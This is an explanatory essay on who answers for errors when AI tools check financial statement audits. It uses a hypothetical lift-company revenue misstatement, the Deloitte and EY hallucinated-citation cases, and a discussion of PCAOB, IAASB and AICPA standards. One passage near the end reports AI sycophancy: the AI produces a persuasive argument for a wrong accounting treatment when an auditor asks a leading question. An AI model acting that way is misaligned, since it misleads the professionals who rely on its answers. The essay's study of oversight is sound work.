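Suppose the lift company is listed in the United States. It booked the whole $120,000 contract as this year's revenue, and its bookkeeping software did not flag the entry. The audit firm's AI compared all 10,000 invoices with their contracts and flagged 239, but not this one. The company therefore reported a profit of $2 million instead of $1.91 million. This hid a breach of its loan terms, so the bank left the loan in place. Eighteen months later the company failed, and the bank lost $500,000 that it could have recovered by calling in the loan.

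| Party | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | How the system reads contracts, and how the vendor tests it | That it tends to miss revenue booked too early, but nothing about this contract |
| Company staff | The entry, and which documents the software could read | That the contract ran for twelve months |
| Chief executive and finance director | The company's controls, including its choice of software | Whether anyone had tested the software, but probably not this entry |
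| Audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor | The choice of auditor | That AI did most of the checking, if they asked |
| Audit firm | Which AI its teams use, and how much time they get | What kinds of error the AI misses, if the firm ran seeded tests |
| Engagement partner | The audit plan, including how many unflagged invoices staff opened | What was in the contracts the team read, and a summary of the rest |
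| Regulator | Inspections and penalties | Very little before an inspection or a complaint |

The law places most of the responsibility on the executives and the auditors, although the staff knew most about the contract and the vendor knew most about the software.

### What the law can hold each of them to

Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, exclude indirect losses, and make the customer responsible for checking the output. An audit firm that pays $30,000 a year for its software might recover only $30,000 from the vendor towards a $500,000 claim. Large firms can negotiate better terms, but some build their own tools, so they have no vendor to share the loss. An opinion piece in the Woodard Report, a trade publication, warns accountants that they and their firms bear the consequences of a bad automated entry.

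An accountant at the lift company who honestly misread the rule might lose their job but would rarely face a regulator, although knowingly falsifying the books is illegal.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance director must certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and that, to their knowledge, the accounts contain no material misstatement. To convict an executive of false certification, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was wrong, which protects executives who trusted the software in good faith. But under stock exchange rules, a listed company that restates its accounts must take back bonuses its executives would not have earned on the correct figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong.

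Directors on the audit committee have more protection. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, courts hold directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

The company can sue the audit firm for negligence, but it has to show that the firm's work was poor, not just that it missed a misstatement. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly. A lender may find it hard to sue for negligence. Since *Ultramares v. Touche* in 1931, New York courts have generally required a close relationship between the lender and the auditor, though some other states allow these suits more readily.

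Auditing standards make the engagement partner responsible for the audit whatever tools the team used, and the PCAOB can fine the partner or bar them from auditing listed companies. The regulator rarely has to compensate anyone for an error it missed. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the regulator's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to make accounting stronger but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

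The bank could therefore bear the whole loss even though several parties contributed to it. The same limits would apply if a tired senior had missed the contract, so AI didn't create this problem.

### When the signer could not have checked

An accountability gap exists when an error causes harm and nobody who controlled the check can be held to answer for the error. The partner in the lift example signed an opinion that covered 9,761 invoices the AI had passed and nobody had opened. That alone does not create a gap, since a partner whose team tests a sample of 200 also signs for 9,800 unopened invoices.

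AI changes how the partner can find out what happened. A partner can ask a junior auditor which contracts they read and why they accepted an entry, and may know from earlier jobs how good the junior is. When AI has done the work, the partner depends on records of it.

If the company never gave the AI the scanned lift contract, the blame would fall mainly on the company. If the AI opened the contract and misread the dates, it would fall mainly on the vendor or the firm that chose the software. If somebody on the audit team changed a setting so that the AI skipped contracts under $150,000, it would fall mainly on the audit team. If nobody recorded what the AI examined, each can plausibly blame the others.

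Without records, outsiders may be unable to tell whether AI was involved. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in one paper and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. The other two papers were not official Accenture publications.

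Records can also show when a reviewer signed off too quickly to have checked the work. If it takes ten minutes to compare an invoice with its contract, 239 flags take about 40 hours. A junior who closed them all in four hours averaged about a minute on each. Some false alarms are obvious within a minute, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but a partner who saw those times should ask how the junior checked the flags.

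A partner who can't check every item can still check the system, by asking how many planted revenue errors it missed in tests or by having staff open a random sample of the invoices it passed. A partner who could have done this but didn't has a poor excuse for not knowing about an error. The excuse is better if the firm ran no tests, kept no records and allowed no time for a sample. In that case the firm's leaders should answer for the error, because they designed a check that nobody could supervise.

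Britton (2026), in *AI in audit*, argues that most firms have not worked out who is accountable when a planned human check doesn't happen. Britton cites a survey of 1,005 audit and accounting professionals in which two-thirds of firms had AI in their strategy or in pilots, but only 7% called themselves extremely prepared. "Extremely prepared" is a high bar, however, and Britton's employer, Thomson Reuters, sells audit software.

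### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented AI failures at the big accounting firms come from consulting and marketing. The Deloitte and EY cases below were not financial statement audits, but they show how firms respond when AI errors get past their reviewers.

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired Deloitte to examine the IT system behind its rules for penalising welfare recipients. Deloitte called the work an independent assurance review, though it covered computer code and policy rather than accounts. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist. It also included a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media (Newsday, 2025).

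Deloitte explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. At the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against its sources. The review of the output corrected some errors but missed others.

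The client had approved an AI tool for analysing code, but not for these uses. In its reply of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department what caused the errors. The department wrote that Deloitte had apologised but had never mentioned AI. It also noted Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

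Deloitte refunded roughly 22% of the contract's original value, which CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000. The $290,000 that often appears in headlines is the price of the whole contract in US dollars.

Deloitte's accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that the AI output had been reviewed in line with its policies. In October its chief executive apologised, and Deloitte's letter (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter does not name the processes or the people involved.

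Deloitte's chief risk officer had meanwhile directed a second review, after which the firm said that its findings and recommendations still stood. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected version from 3 February 2026, seven months after the original.

Deloitte answered for the errors mainly because its client had a contract and could demand money back. The bank in the lift example has no contract with the auditor. Even a client with a contract may not recover its full loss, since Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability. The errors also came to light within seven weeks because anyone could look up the footnotes, whereas outsiders can't look up entries in a company's ledger.

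### EY's $200 billion error

In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. Its executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said 30–50% of them went unused. Page 10, however, gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out that the total would have to be at least $400 billion if at most half of all points are unused. The report cited a Forbes article and a McKinsey study for the two figures, but GPTZero found that neither existed. The McKinsey reference had appeared word for word in a blog post six months earlier.

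The $200 billion was an inconsistent claim about a market, not a misstatement in anyone's accounts. Reports differ on how many references were bad. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that GPTZero judged 16 of the 27 references (59%) to be invented. Information Age gives more than 70%, which may come from GPTZero's separate estimate that AI wrote 72% of the text.

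EY withdrew the report and said it was examining how the report had been approved and that no client assignment was involved, according to the International Accounting Bulletin.

Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the professional body ACCA, blames reviewers who trust machine output too much and argues that traditional reviews, which look for human mistakes, need redesigning for AI. But in a discussion reported in Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, accounting firms all agreed that overseeing AI is little different from overseeing staff. The EY and Deloitte cases support Ghani only in part. As Ghani notes, comparing EY's figures with each other would have exposed the contradiction, and looking up Deloitte's sources would have exposed the fake ones. Those are ordinary checks, so the problem may be that nobody did them properly.

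KPMG and PwC have had similar trouble. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). PwC also published reports containing AI hallucinations, according to The Irish Times (2026, *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*).

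None of these cases involved a lawsuit or enforcement action over AI in an audit or set of accounts, though that doesn't rule out such actions elsewhere. The documents in these cases were public, but audit working papers are confidential, so similar errors in them would be much harder for outsiders to spot.

### Can a second AI be the independent reviewer?

People can't check everything an AI has checked, so a firm might have a second AI do it. Some firms already sell something close to this. *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) reports on external quality assessments, which are outside reviews of an internal audit department, by a team made up mainly of AI agents.

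In Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, Jim Germer argues that AI cannot vouch for AI. Germer gives three conditions for an independent audit: the auditor must be independent of the entity it examines, have unrestricted access to the records, and apply a standard set by someone else. Germer argues that AI meets none of them because the developer decides what "reliable" means, trains the system, tests it and reports the results. An accountant who signs work from such a system takes on the developer's liability without being paid for it.

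Davis (2026) replied in June with *'AI cannot audit itself' — a response*. Germer (2026) returned to the argument in October, after the AI errors at large firms, in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*.

Those errors are weak evidence on this point. The Deloitte case involved a failed review of AI output, but nothing in Deloitte's letters suggests that a second AI did the review. The EY case even supports the opposite view, because GPTZero used software to find the invented references and a person then confirmed them. Germer also cites statements from chatbots that users can't fully verify their reliability. But Germer says that an AI's statements about its own reliability are no better than a manager's unaudited assurances, and that should apply to these statements too.

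Germer makes a good case against letting developers certify their own systems, but the case against using a different company's AI as a second reviewer is weaker. That AI can be given the whole ledger and apply the same accounting rules as a human auditor, and its developer may have no stake in the first system. However, the two systems may still make the same mistakes, since Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models overlapped more than those of people and AI. If both systems misread lift contracts, their agreement is little evidence that the accounts are right.

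The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society at George Mason University describes an arrangement in which one AI does the work, another checks it, and people set the standards and interpret the results. It also sees strong arguments for independent outside auditors of AI.

Ed Blount of CSFME, a research group that studies financial markets, suggests using AI to test a financial report's logic with formal proofs. Such a system could prove that three months of a twelve-month, $120,000 contract give $30,000 of revenue. CSFME acknowledges that the system could not prove that the recorded start date is right.

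A second AI can add a useful check, especially if tests with planted errors show that it catches what the first one misses. But nobody can fine an AI or take away its licence, so a person or firm still has to answer for the result.

### Would the proposed remedies help?

Naming an owner for each check makes it harder to assume that somebody else did it. But EY's report was credited to two partners and a senior manager and still contained the errors. In the lift example, the owner of the revenue check would need the authority to change the AI's settings and the time to open contracts it had not flagged. Without both, naming an owner only determines who will be blamed for a missed error. Wiles and colleagues also recommend named owners, but they did not test the idea in their experiment with AI "employees".

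Logs would help most with working out what went wrong. Britton wants every AI output to cite its source so that the partner can trace the conclusion back to the documents. This works for errors the AI flags, but a missed error produces no output to trace, so the log also needs to list the items the AI passed and the documents it opened for each. It should keep the model version, the settings and the original answers, because running the check again may give a different result, as Huang and colleagues found in their audit tests.

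A log wouldn't have caught the lift company's error. But once somebody had found it, the audit firm could use the log to check quickly whether the AI had read the contract, and to search for other contracts it had handled the same way.

Making vendors liable would give them a reason to look for their software's weaknesses and tell customers about them. It would also lead to arguments about who caused the error. Peng and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the agent software around it, so a vendor could often blame the customer's set-up, sometimes rightly. Vendors might also raise their prices or refuse to sell to auditors. A more modest contract could let the audit firm run seeded tests, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and lift the liability cap if the vendor concealed a known weakness.

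Disclosure of AI use can fail because staff do not disclose it or because they leave out relevant tools. Deloitte had a policy of telling clients about AI use, but its team did not follow it. When Deloitte corrected the report, it added a description of the AI tool that the client had approved for analysing code. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out that the corrected report did not mention the tools the team had used on the citations, although those tools had caused the errors.

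The lift company's audit committee would have needed to know that staff opened only the 239 invoices the AI flagged, and how many revenue errors the AI had missed in tests. It could then have asked for more checking before the company published its accounts. A statement that the auditor "used AI" would have been of little use to the committee. The bank saw only the published report, so it would have learned nothing from a private disclosure to the committee.

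## What auditing standards say about human judgement

The engagement partner who signs an audit opinion is responsible for it, whatever software the team used. Standard-setters also specify what auditors must do before they sign. Most of these rules barely mention AI, but they regulate its use indirectly through requirements for the people who use it.

### The rules and their status

Most countries outside the United States use or adapt the IAASB's International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). In the United States, the PCAOB sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets them for most private companies. A separate international board writes a code of ethics for accountants.

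| Rule or guidance | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 200 and ISA 230 | The auditor's general duties; audit records | In force since 2009 |
| ISA 220 (Revised) | The engagement partner's duties | In force for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022 |
| ISQM 1 | Audit firms' quality systems | In force since 15 December 2022 |
| ISA 500 | Audit evidence | In force, with a revision under way |
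| International ethics code, technology rules | Relying on technology's output | In force since 15 December 2024 |
| PCAOB AS 1000 | The auditor's general duties | In force for years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
| PCAOB AS 1201 | Supervision | In force |
| PCAOB amendments to AS 1105 and AS 2301 | Evidence from software that analyses electronic data | In force for years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
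| PCAOB QC 1000 | Audit firms' quality systems | Takes effect on 15 December 2026 |
| FRC guidance on AI | AI tools in British audits | Guidance from June 2025, not binding |
| AICPA practice aid on AI | AI at companies and audit firms | Guidance from October 2026, not binding |

The PCAOB's amendments cover what it calls "technology-assisted analysis". The lift company's financial year starts on 1 January, so its 2026 audit is among the first they apply to.

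QC 1000 was originally due to take effect in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The PCAOB postponed it by a year and then loosened some of its requirements in September 2026. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026), and the standard is still due to take effect on 15 December (Prickett, 2026).

The international standard on evidence is also due to change. The IAASB published a draft revision in 2022 and later merged the work into a wider project on how auditors respond to risk. For now, the 2009 text still applies, including to auditors who use language models.

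Many people want the American rules to go further. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of letters urging the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda. The board has asked for views on updating its standards for AI, and its chief auditor's office is setting up a process for firms with novel AI questions, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' association.

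### What auditors may leave to software

None of these rules lists tasks that auditors must do without software. The PCAOB's revised evidence standard describes inspection as examining information on paper, in electronic form or in other media, and this description does not require a human reader. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) notes that auditors already run software over every transaction in an account. One investor group wanted the board to make certain tools compulsory, but the board considered this outside the project's scope.

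According to the same document, the amendments do not deal specifically with AI. But software that compares 10,000 invoices with their contracts analyses electronic information, so the amendments seem to govern what auditors do with its results, whether or not the software contains a language model.

In October 2025, the AICPA published questions and answers on the use of technology in audits of private companies. RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) reports that they cover whether American standards permit automated tools and how auditors can use these tools to analyse whole populations. According to Ho's *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits*, the AICPA sees the technology as a way to improve risk assessment and tailor the tests that follow.

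The rules on quality and ethics set most of the conditions for using a tool. ISQM 1 makes the firm responsible for obtaining or developing suitable technology, maintaining it and using it properly. Its guidance suggests checking whether the input data are complete, whether the software works as designed, and whether staff have the skills to use it.

The ethics code requires an accountant who intends to use technology's output to determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. Relevant factors include whether anybody has tested the technology for that purpose and whether the accountant can understand and explain it, or has access to somebody who can. This test is useful because firms usually approve tools for more general use. A tool that finds odd journal entries well may be unsuitable for checking when the lift company earned its revenue.

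An auditor who is allowed to use an AI tool may still not be allowed to enter some data into it. CalCPA warns that uploading client data to an outside AI platform without the client's consent and a suitable data agreement may breach the duty of confidentiality.

### What has to stay with a person

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires auditors to be competent, which the board defines in terms of knowledge, skill and ability. Auditors develop these through education, supervised experience and training. They must also exercise professional judgement and scepticism. Scepticism includes weighing evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it, and not accepting evidence that is less than persuasive.

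The engagement partner has duties that no tool can take over. The partner must assign and supervise the team's work and make sure that the team plans and performs the audit properly and deals with significant findings. The partner must also determine that the significant judgements behind the audit report are appropriate and rest on enough suitable evidence.

Under ISA 220 (Revised), the audit partner may delegate tasks but keeps overall responsibility, and must review the records of significant matters and judgements before signing the audit report. The partner does not have to review every working paper, and so can comply without looking at most of what an AI did.

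The supervision rules in ISA 220 and AS 1201 both assume that people do the work. ISA 220 defines the audit team as partners, staff and other individuals. Under AS 1201, supervisors explain the work to team members, tell them to raise significant issues, and review whether they did the work, met its objectives and reached conclusions that the results support.

An audit firm can apply these rules to AI in two ways. If it treats the AI like a junior auditor, somebody reads the AI's working papers and asks whether the results support each conclusion. If it treats the AI like a calculator, the firm tests it in advance and the team mainly checks that it used the tool correctly. The second approach is much cheaper and suits a fixed rule check, which does the same thing every time. It suits a language model less well, because the model can handle one contract properly and misread the next.

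Under the AICPA's practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, partners should understand the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them, and ensure that staff use them appropriately (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). The aid also leaves supervision, review and conclusions to the auditor (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor, said that "the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion".

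Bacudo reports that auditors should also find out early how far the company itself relies on AI. This matters because the company's software and the auditor's AI may make the same mistakes. The AICPA plans to add more detailed advice on assessing risk and evidence in such cases.

ISA 220's guidance lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism, and suggests ways to counter them. The ethics code also describes automation bias. The PCAOB's AS 1000 does not name it, but requires auditors to consider their own potential bias. These passages are sensible, but they don't specify a procedure, and a warning alone does not ensure that an auditor will open a contract the AI has cleared.

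### What the audit file must show

Under ISA 230, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found and how it reached its significant judgements. The file must also show who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates. The PCAOB has a similar requirement, and AS 1000 describes the file as the basis for reviewing the quality of the audit.

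A reviewer learns much less from a name and a date when an AI tool did the work, because there is no colleague to ask. Read strictly, the experienced-auditor test would require auditors to keep much of the log described in the previous section, including the model version and the documents the AI opened, though the standard does not list these items.

ISA 230's guidance allows an auditor who tests every item above a certain amount to describe the population and the scope of the test instead of listing each item. Under the same approach, a record that an AI tested "all 10,000 revenue entries" could be enough, and a firm might conclude that it does not need to keep a log of each entry.

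The FRC's guidance (2025) gives British auditors more specific help by working through a hypothetical AI tool that looks for potentially fraudulent journal entries. It describes judgements the firm makes when developing the tool and the audit team makes when using it, and discusses how to document them. The FRC presents the example as one coherent approach, not the only reasonable one.

Recording the two kinds of judgement separately makes the audit file easier to check. In the lift company's audit, the firm would record how it tested the AI on revenue contracts in general. The audit team would record why those tests were relevant to this company, whose older contracts exist only as scans. If the firm had tested the AI only on clean digital contracts, a reviewer who compared the two records would notice that the tests did not cover scans.

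### An AI flags 40 revenue entries and clears the rest

Suppose the lift company recorded 10,000 revenue entries in 2026. The audit firm's AI tests them all, flags 40 and clears the other 9,960. How much work remains depends largely on what the AI did before it cleared an entry.

American auditors ordinarily have to presume a risk of fraud in revenue. For such a risk, the PCAOB requires tests of details, which examine individual items in the account, for example by checking the date, amount or contract terms of a sale. Comparing totals with expectations isn't enough. The auditor also has to test each selected item with procedures that suit the purpose of the test.

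If the AI opened every contract, read its dates and recalculated the revenue, the firm can reasonably argue that it tested all 10,000 entries for timing. If the AI only scored each entry by how unusual it looked, it would be more accurate to say the AI picked 40 entries for testing and nobody has tested the other 9,960.

This distinction affects what the auditor must do next. When auditors select specific items, AS 2301 requires them to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement, alone or in combination. If there is, they must do further tests. As worded, this requirement does not apply when the auditor has tested every item, although the auditor still needs enough evidence for the opinion. A team short of time therefore has a reason to describe a scoring exercise as a test of every item.

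In its comments on the draft rule, which the PCAOB later adopted, the CAQ (2023), which represents audit firms, asked for more guidance on audit procedures that cover 100% of a population.

#### The 40 flags

Auditors must investigate the flags and determine whether they indicate, individually or together, misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Suppose that 30 of the 40 flags are real errors, and that 12 of those come from one sales office that books annual contracts in full. Correcting the 30 entries fixes those misstatements, but the 12 from one office also suggest that a control has failed there and the team should look at the office's other contracts.

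If the sales manager gives a reason to dismiss a flag, the auditor needs evidence for that reason. The PCAOB's draft included a note on this. The final paragraph omits the note, but the general duty to be sceptical leads to the same requirement.

#### The data

The AI worked from files that the company supplied. Auditors must test whether this information is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. The new rules add a duty for electronic information that the company received from outsiders, such as purchase orders and shipping documents. The auditor must understand where it came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. Otherwise, an altered purchase order could lead the AI to clear a sale that never happened.

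Five months before this rule took effect, the CAQ (2025) told the PCAOB that some audit firms doubted they could comply with it. The PCAOB has since published staff guidance and a policy statement on how to implement the rule.

#### The 9,960 cleared entries

The number of flags alone does not show how many errors remain. Suppose that the 30 real errors overstated revenue by $600,000, and that the firm has tested the AI with seeded errors of the same kind:

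| Share of seeded errors the AI caught | Estimated errors still among the cleared entries | Estimated overstatement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 or 8 | $150,000 |
| 40% | 45 | $900,000 |

If the tolerable misstatement for revenue is $300,000, the first estimate could support a decision to stop testing, but the second could not. None of the standards requires this calculation, which is rough because it assumes that the missed errors are about as large as the ones found and that real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones. But without some estimate of the AI's detection rate, the auditor has little basis for deciding whether a material misstatement is reasonably possible in the rest.

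The auditor also needs to know what the AI did with contracts it couldn't read. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that auditors can defend AI-based work only if they recognise which questions a person still has to settle. If the software can only flag or clear an entry, it may have cleared some because the scan was illegible. A third result, "not tested", would show the team which contracts to open. If the AI marked 300 contracts this way, the team could no longer claim to have tested the whole population, but it would know which contracts had not been tested.

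A firm may want to use one AI run both to decide which contracts are risky and to test them. The PCAOB allows this if the procedure achieves both objectives. Ranking contracts by risk achieves only the first. Because the AI tests only recorded entries, the team also needs a separate procedure for unrecorded sales.

Before signing, the partner has to decide whether all this is enough evidence about revenue. The partner does not have to open the 9,960 contracts the AI cleared, but cannot rely on that clearance without knowing what the AI examined and how often it misses errors.

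### Real checking or only a signature

The rules make proper checking more likely for the 40 flagged entries than for the 9,960 cleared ones. Auditors have a direct duty to investigate the flags, and an inspector can see from the file whether they did. How much they check the cleared entries depends on how they classify the test and whether they think a material misstatement is reasonably possible. An auditor who trusts the AI too much will probably misjudge that possibility.

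The standards set neither a minimum sample for checking entries that the tool has cleared nor a minimum detection rate for the tool, so two teams might do very different amounts of checking and both sincerely believe that they had complied. Suppose that one team opens 60 cleared entries at random and finds nothing wrong. Another team opens none and writes in the file that the firm has approved the tool and that the team sees no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in those entries. An inspector could well criticise the second team for having too little evidence. But the first team's evidence is also limited, because 60 entries without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, or almost 500 wrong entries.

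The second team's reliance on the firm's approval also looks weaker in light of the FRC's 2025 review of how the six largest British audit firms approve automated tools. The FRC found that firms tracked how much their teams used the tools but did not formally measure the effect on audit quality. A firm may have tested a tool well before releasing it and still not know whether audits find more misstatements as a result, so a partner can infer less from the firm's approval than it seems. The finding covers automated tools in general, so it does not show that AI tools perform badly.

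Auditors do not always carry out even their direct duties. Before adopting its amendments, the PCAOB found that some auditors had broken its rules when evaluating items identified by software or judging whether data from the company were reliable. Its investor advisers also worried that auditors using such software relied too much on information from the company.

QC 1000 could help where a tool has the same weakness in many audits. If an inspector finds that the AI misread annual contracts at the lift company, and that the audit therefore lacked enough evidence about revenue, the firm must evaluate whether similar deficiencies exist in its other audits. If the firm uses the same tool in 500 audits, this could uncover many errors, but only after someone notices the first failure. The PCAOB (2026) also dropped the requirement for an External QC Function, a role meant to bring in an outside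 view of a firm's quality system, but still requires firms to evaluate their own systems every year.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the rules general. If they set the number of entries to open, it would be too high for a simple rental company and too low for a company with complicated contracts. Teams might also open exactly that number and stop thinking. Detailed rules for a particular kind of AI would soon be out of date. The PCAOB kept its amendments general partly so that they could adapt to new technology, and most commenters supported this. However, many of them also asked for more examples of what to do after testing a whole population, which suggests that general principles alone had left them unsure.

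Requiring firms to measure how well their tools detect errors would avoid most of these problems. The requirement would apply to any kind of software, without fixing the number of contracts auditors must open. A partner who knew that the AI had missed 60% of the revenue errors planted in a test would find it hard to sign the audit report without further checks, and an inspector could easily question a partner who did.

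### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than people

Some accountants think the profession already asks more of AI than of its own staff. *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality* (Rapps, 2026) discusses this double standard and suggests that scepticism about AI could raise the standard of transparency across the whole audit process.

The complaint that AI tools face more scrutiny than human reviewers has some force. People who propose an AI tool have to answer questions about its error rate, explanations and records. Hardly anyone asks for a senior auditor's error rate, although human reviewers miss many seeded errors in experiments. The standards base competence on education, experience and training, and do not require a test of how many misstatements a person misses. When a senior passes an entry, the file may contain no explanation beyond initials and a date.

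Requiring more documentation for an AI's judgements than for a person's can lead to worse audits. Suppose an AI finds 80% of one kind of error and a senior finds 50%. If the firm demands a written explanation for every entry the AI clears, but only initials from the senior, using the senior may be easier even though more errors get through. The PCAOB's research found that some auditors may be reluctant to use data analysis because they are unsure how the regulator will see it. A speech published by the PCAOB (2025) also argued that concerns about AI's accuracy, bias and explainability do not call for barriers to useful innovation.

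There are good reasons to ask extra questions about AI. A widely used tool can repeat one mistake at hundreds of clients, and the regulator can't fine or bar it. The AI may also have cleared thousands of entries that nobody else will look at, whereas several people usually review a junior auditor's work. These reasons justify testing the tool and keeping good records of what it did, but not demanding perfection from it.

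The standards are also less strict on AI than the complaint suggests. The AI guidance from the AICPA and the FRC is not binding, and the FRC's review found that large firms were not measuring their tools' effect on audit quality. Many firms may therefore know little about the detection rate of either their AI or their staff. Testing both on the same seeded errors would be fairer than holding only one to account, and it would show which should check each kind of entry. Staff would probably dislike these tests, and firms would have to avoid punishing them for honest misses, since punishment could make them hide errors.

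### What accountants think

The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) commissioned a year-long study of generative AI and professional judgement. The researchers worked with one mid-sized British firm, Beever and Struthers, now part of Menzies. They surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals, interviewed 50 and carried out four case studies, according to Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows*.

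About 72% of those surveyed worried that generative AI could produce errors or incorrect decisions, 52% worried about client privacy, and only 21% worried about their job security. Most uses were routine, such as writing emails and editing text (53%), summarising meetings or documents (46%), and working in spreadsheets or other software (33%).

While 74% found that AI made their tasks faster, only 22% reported a substantial increase in their overall work rate. Time spent checking the output could explain part of this gap, as could the small share of an accountant's week spent on emails and summaries.

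The study covers one firm, some of whose staff were on the research team, and it includes general accounting work as well as audit. The survey measured what people think about AI's errors rather than how many errors they catch, and an accountant who worries about mistakes can still accept one when busy.

The interviews and case studies show more about where judgement takes place. Leonid Sokolovskyy, one of the researchers, describes professionals who used AI as a "sparring partner" to organise information, explore other lines of reasoning and support every stage of reaching a judgement. The standards require auditors to exercise judgement, but they don't prevent them from forming it in conversation with an AI. If an auditor asks an AI which facts matter, which accounting treatments are possible and what the objections are, the conclusion may depend heavily on the AI's answers, even though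 the auditor signs it.

That kind of help can improve a judgement by raising an objection the auditor had missed, but it can also reinforce a mistake. AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) reports that research into accounting and auditing questions was by far the most common use of AI in a poll at an AICPA conference. It warns of over-reliance and of AI's tendency towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If an auditor asks whether the lift company may book all $120,000 this year, and phrases the question as if the answer were yes, the AI may produce a well-written argument for the wrong treatment.

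The ICAS researchers recommend clear rules on when and how to use AI, safeguards against over-reliance, and clear accountability for decisions. Yasmine Chahed, one of the researchers, argues that firms should not treat generative AI as a single capability, because its risks depend on the type of work. When firms ignore this, it becomes harder to see who is responsible for what. The protocol that Huang, Xiao and Wang proposed follows the same idea. If auditors used it, the audit file would also show what they thought before seeing the AI's answer.
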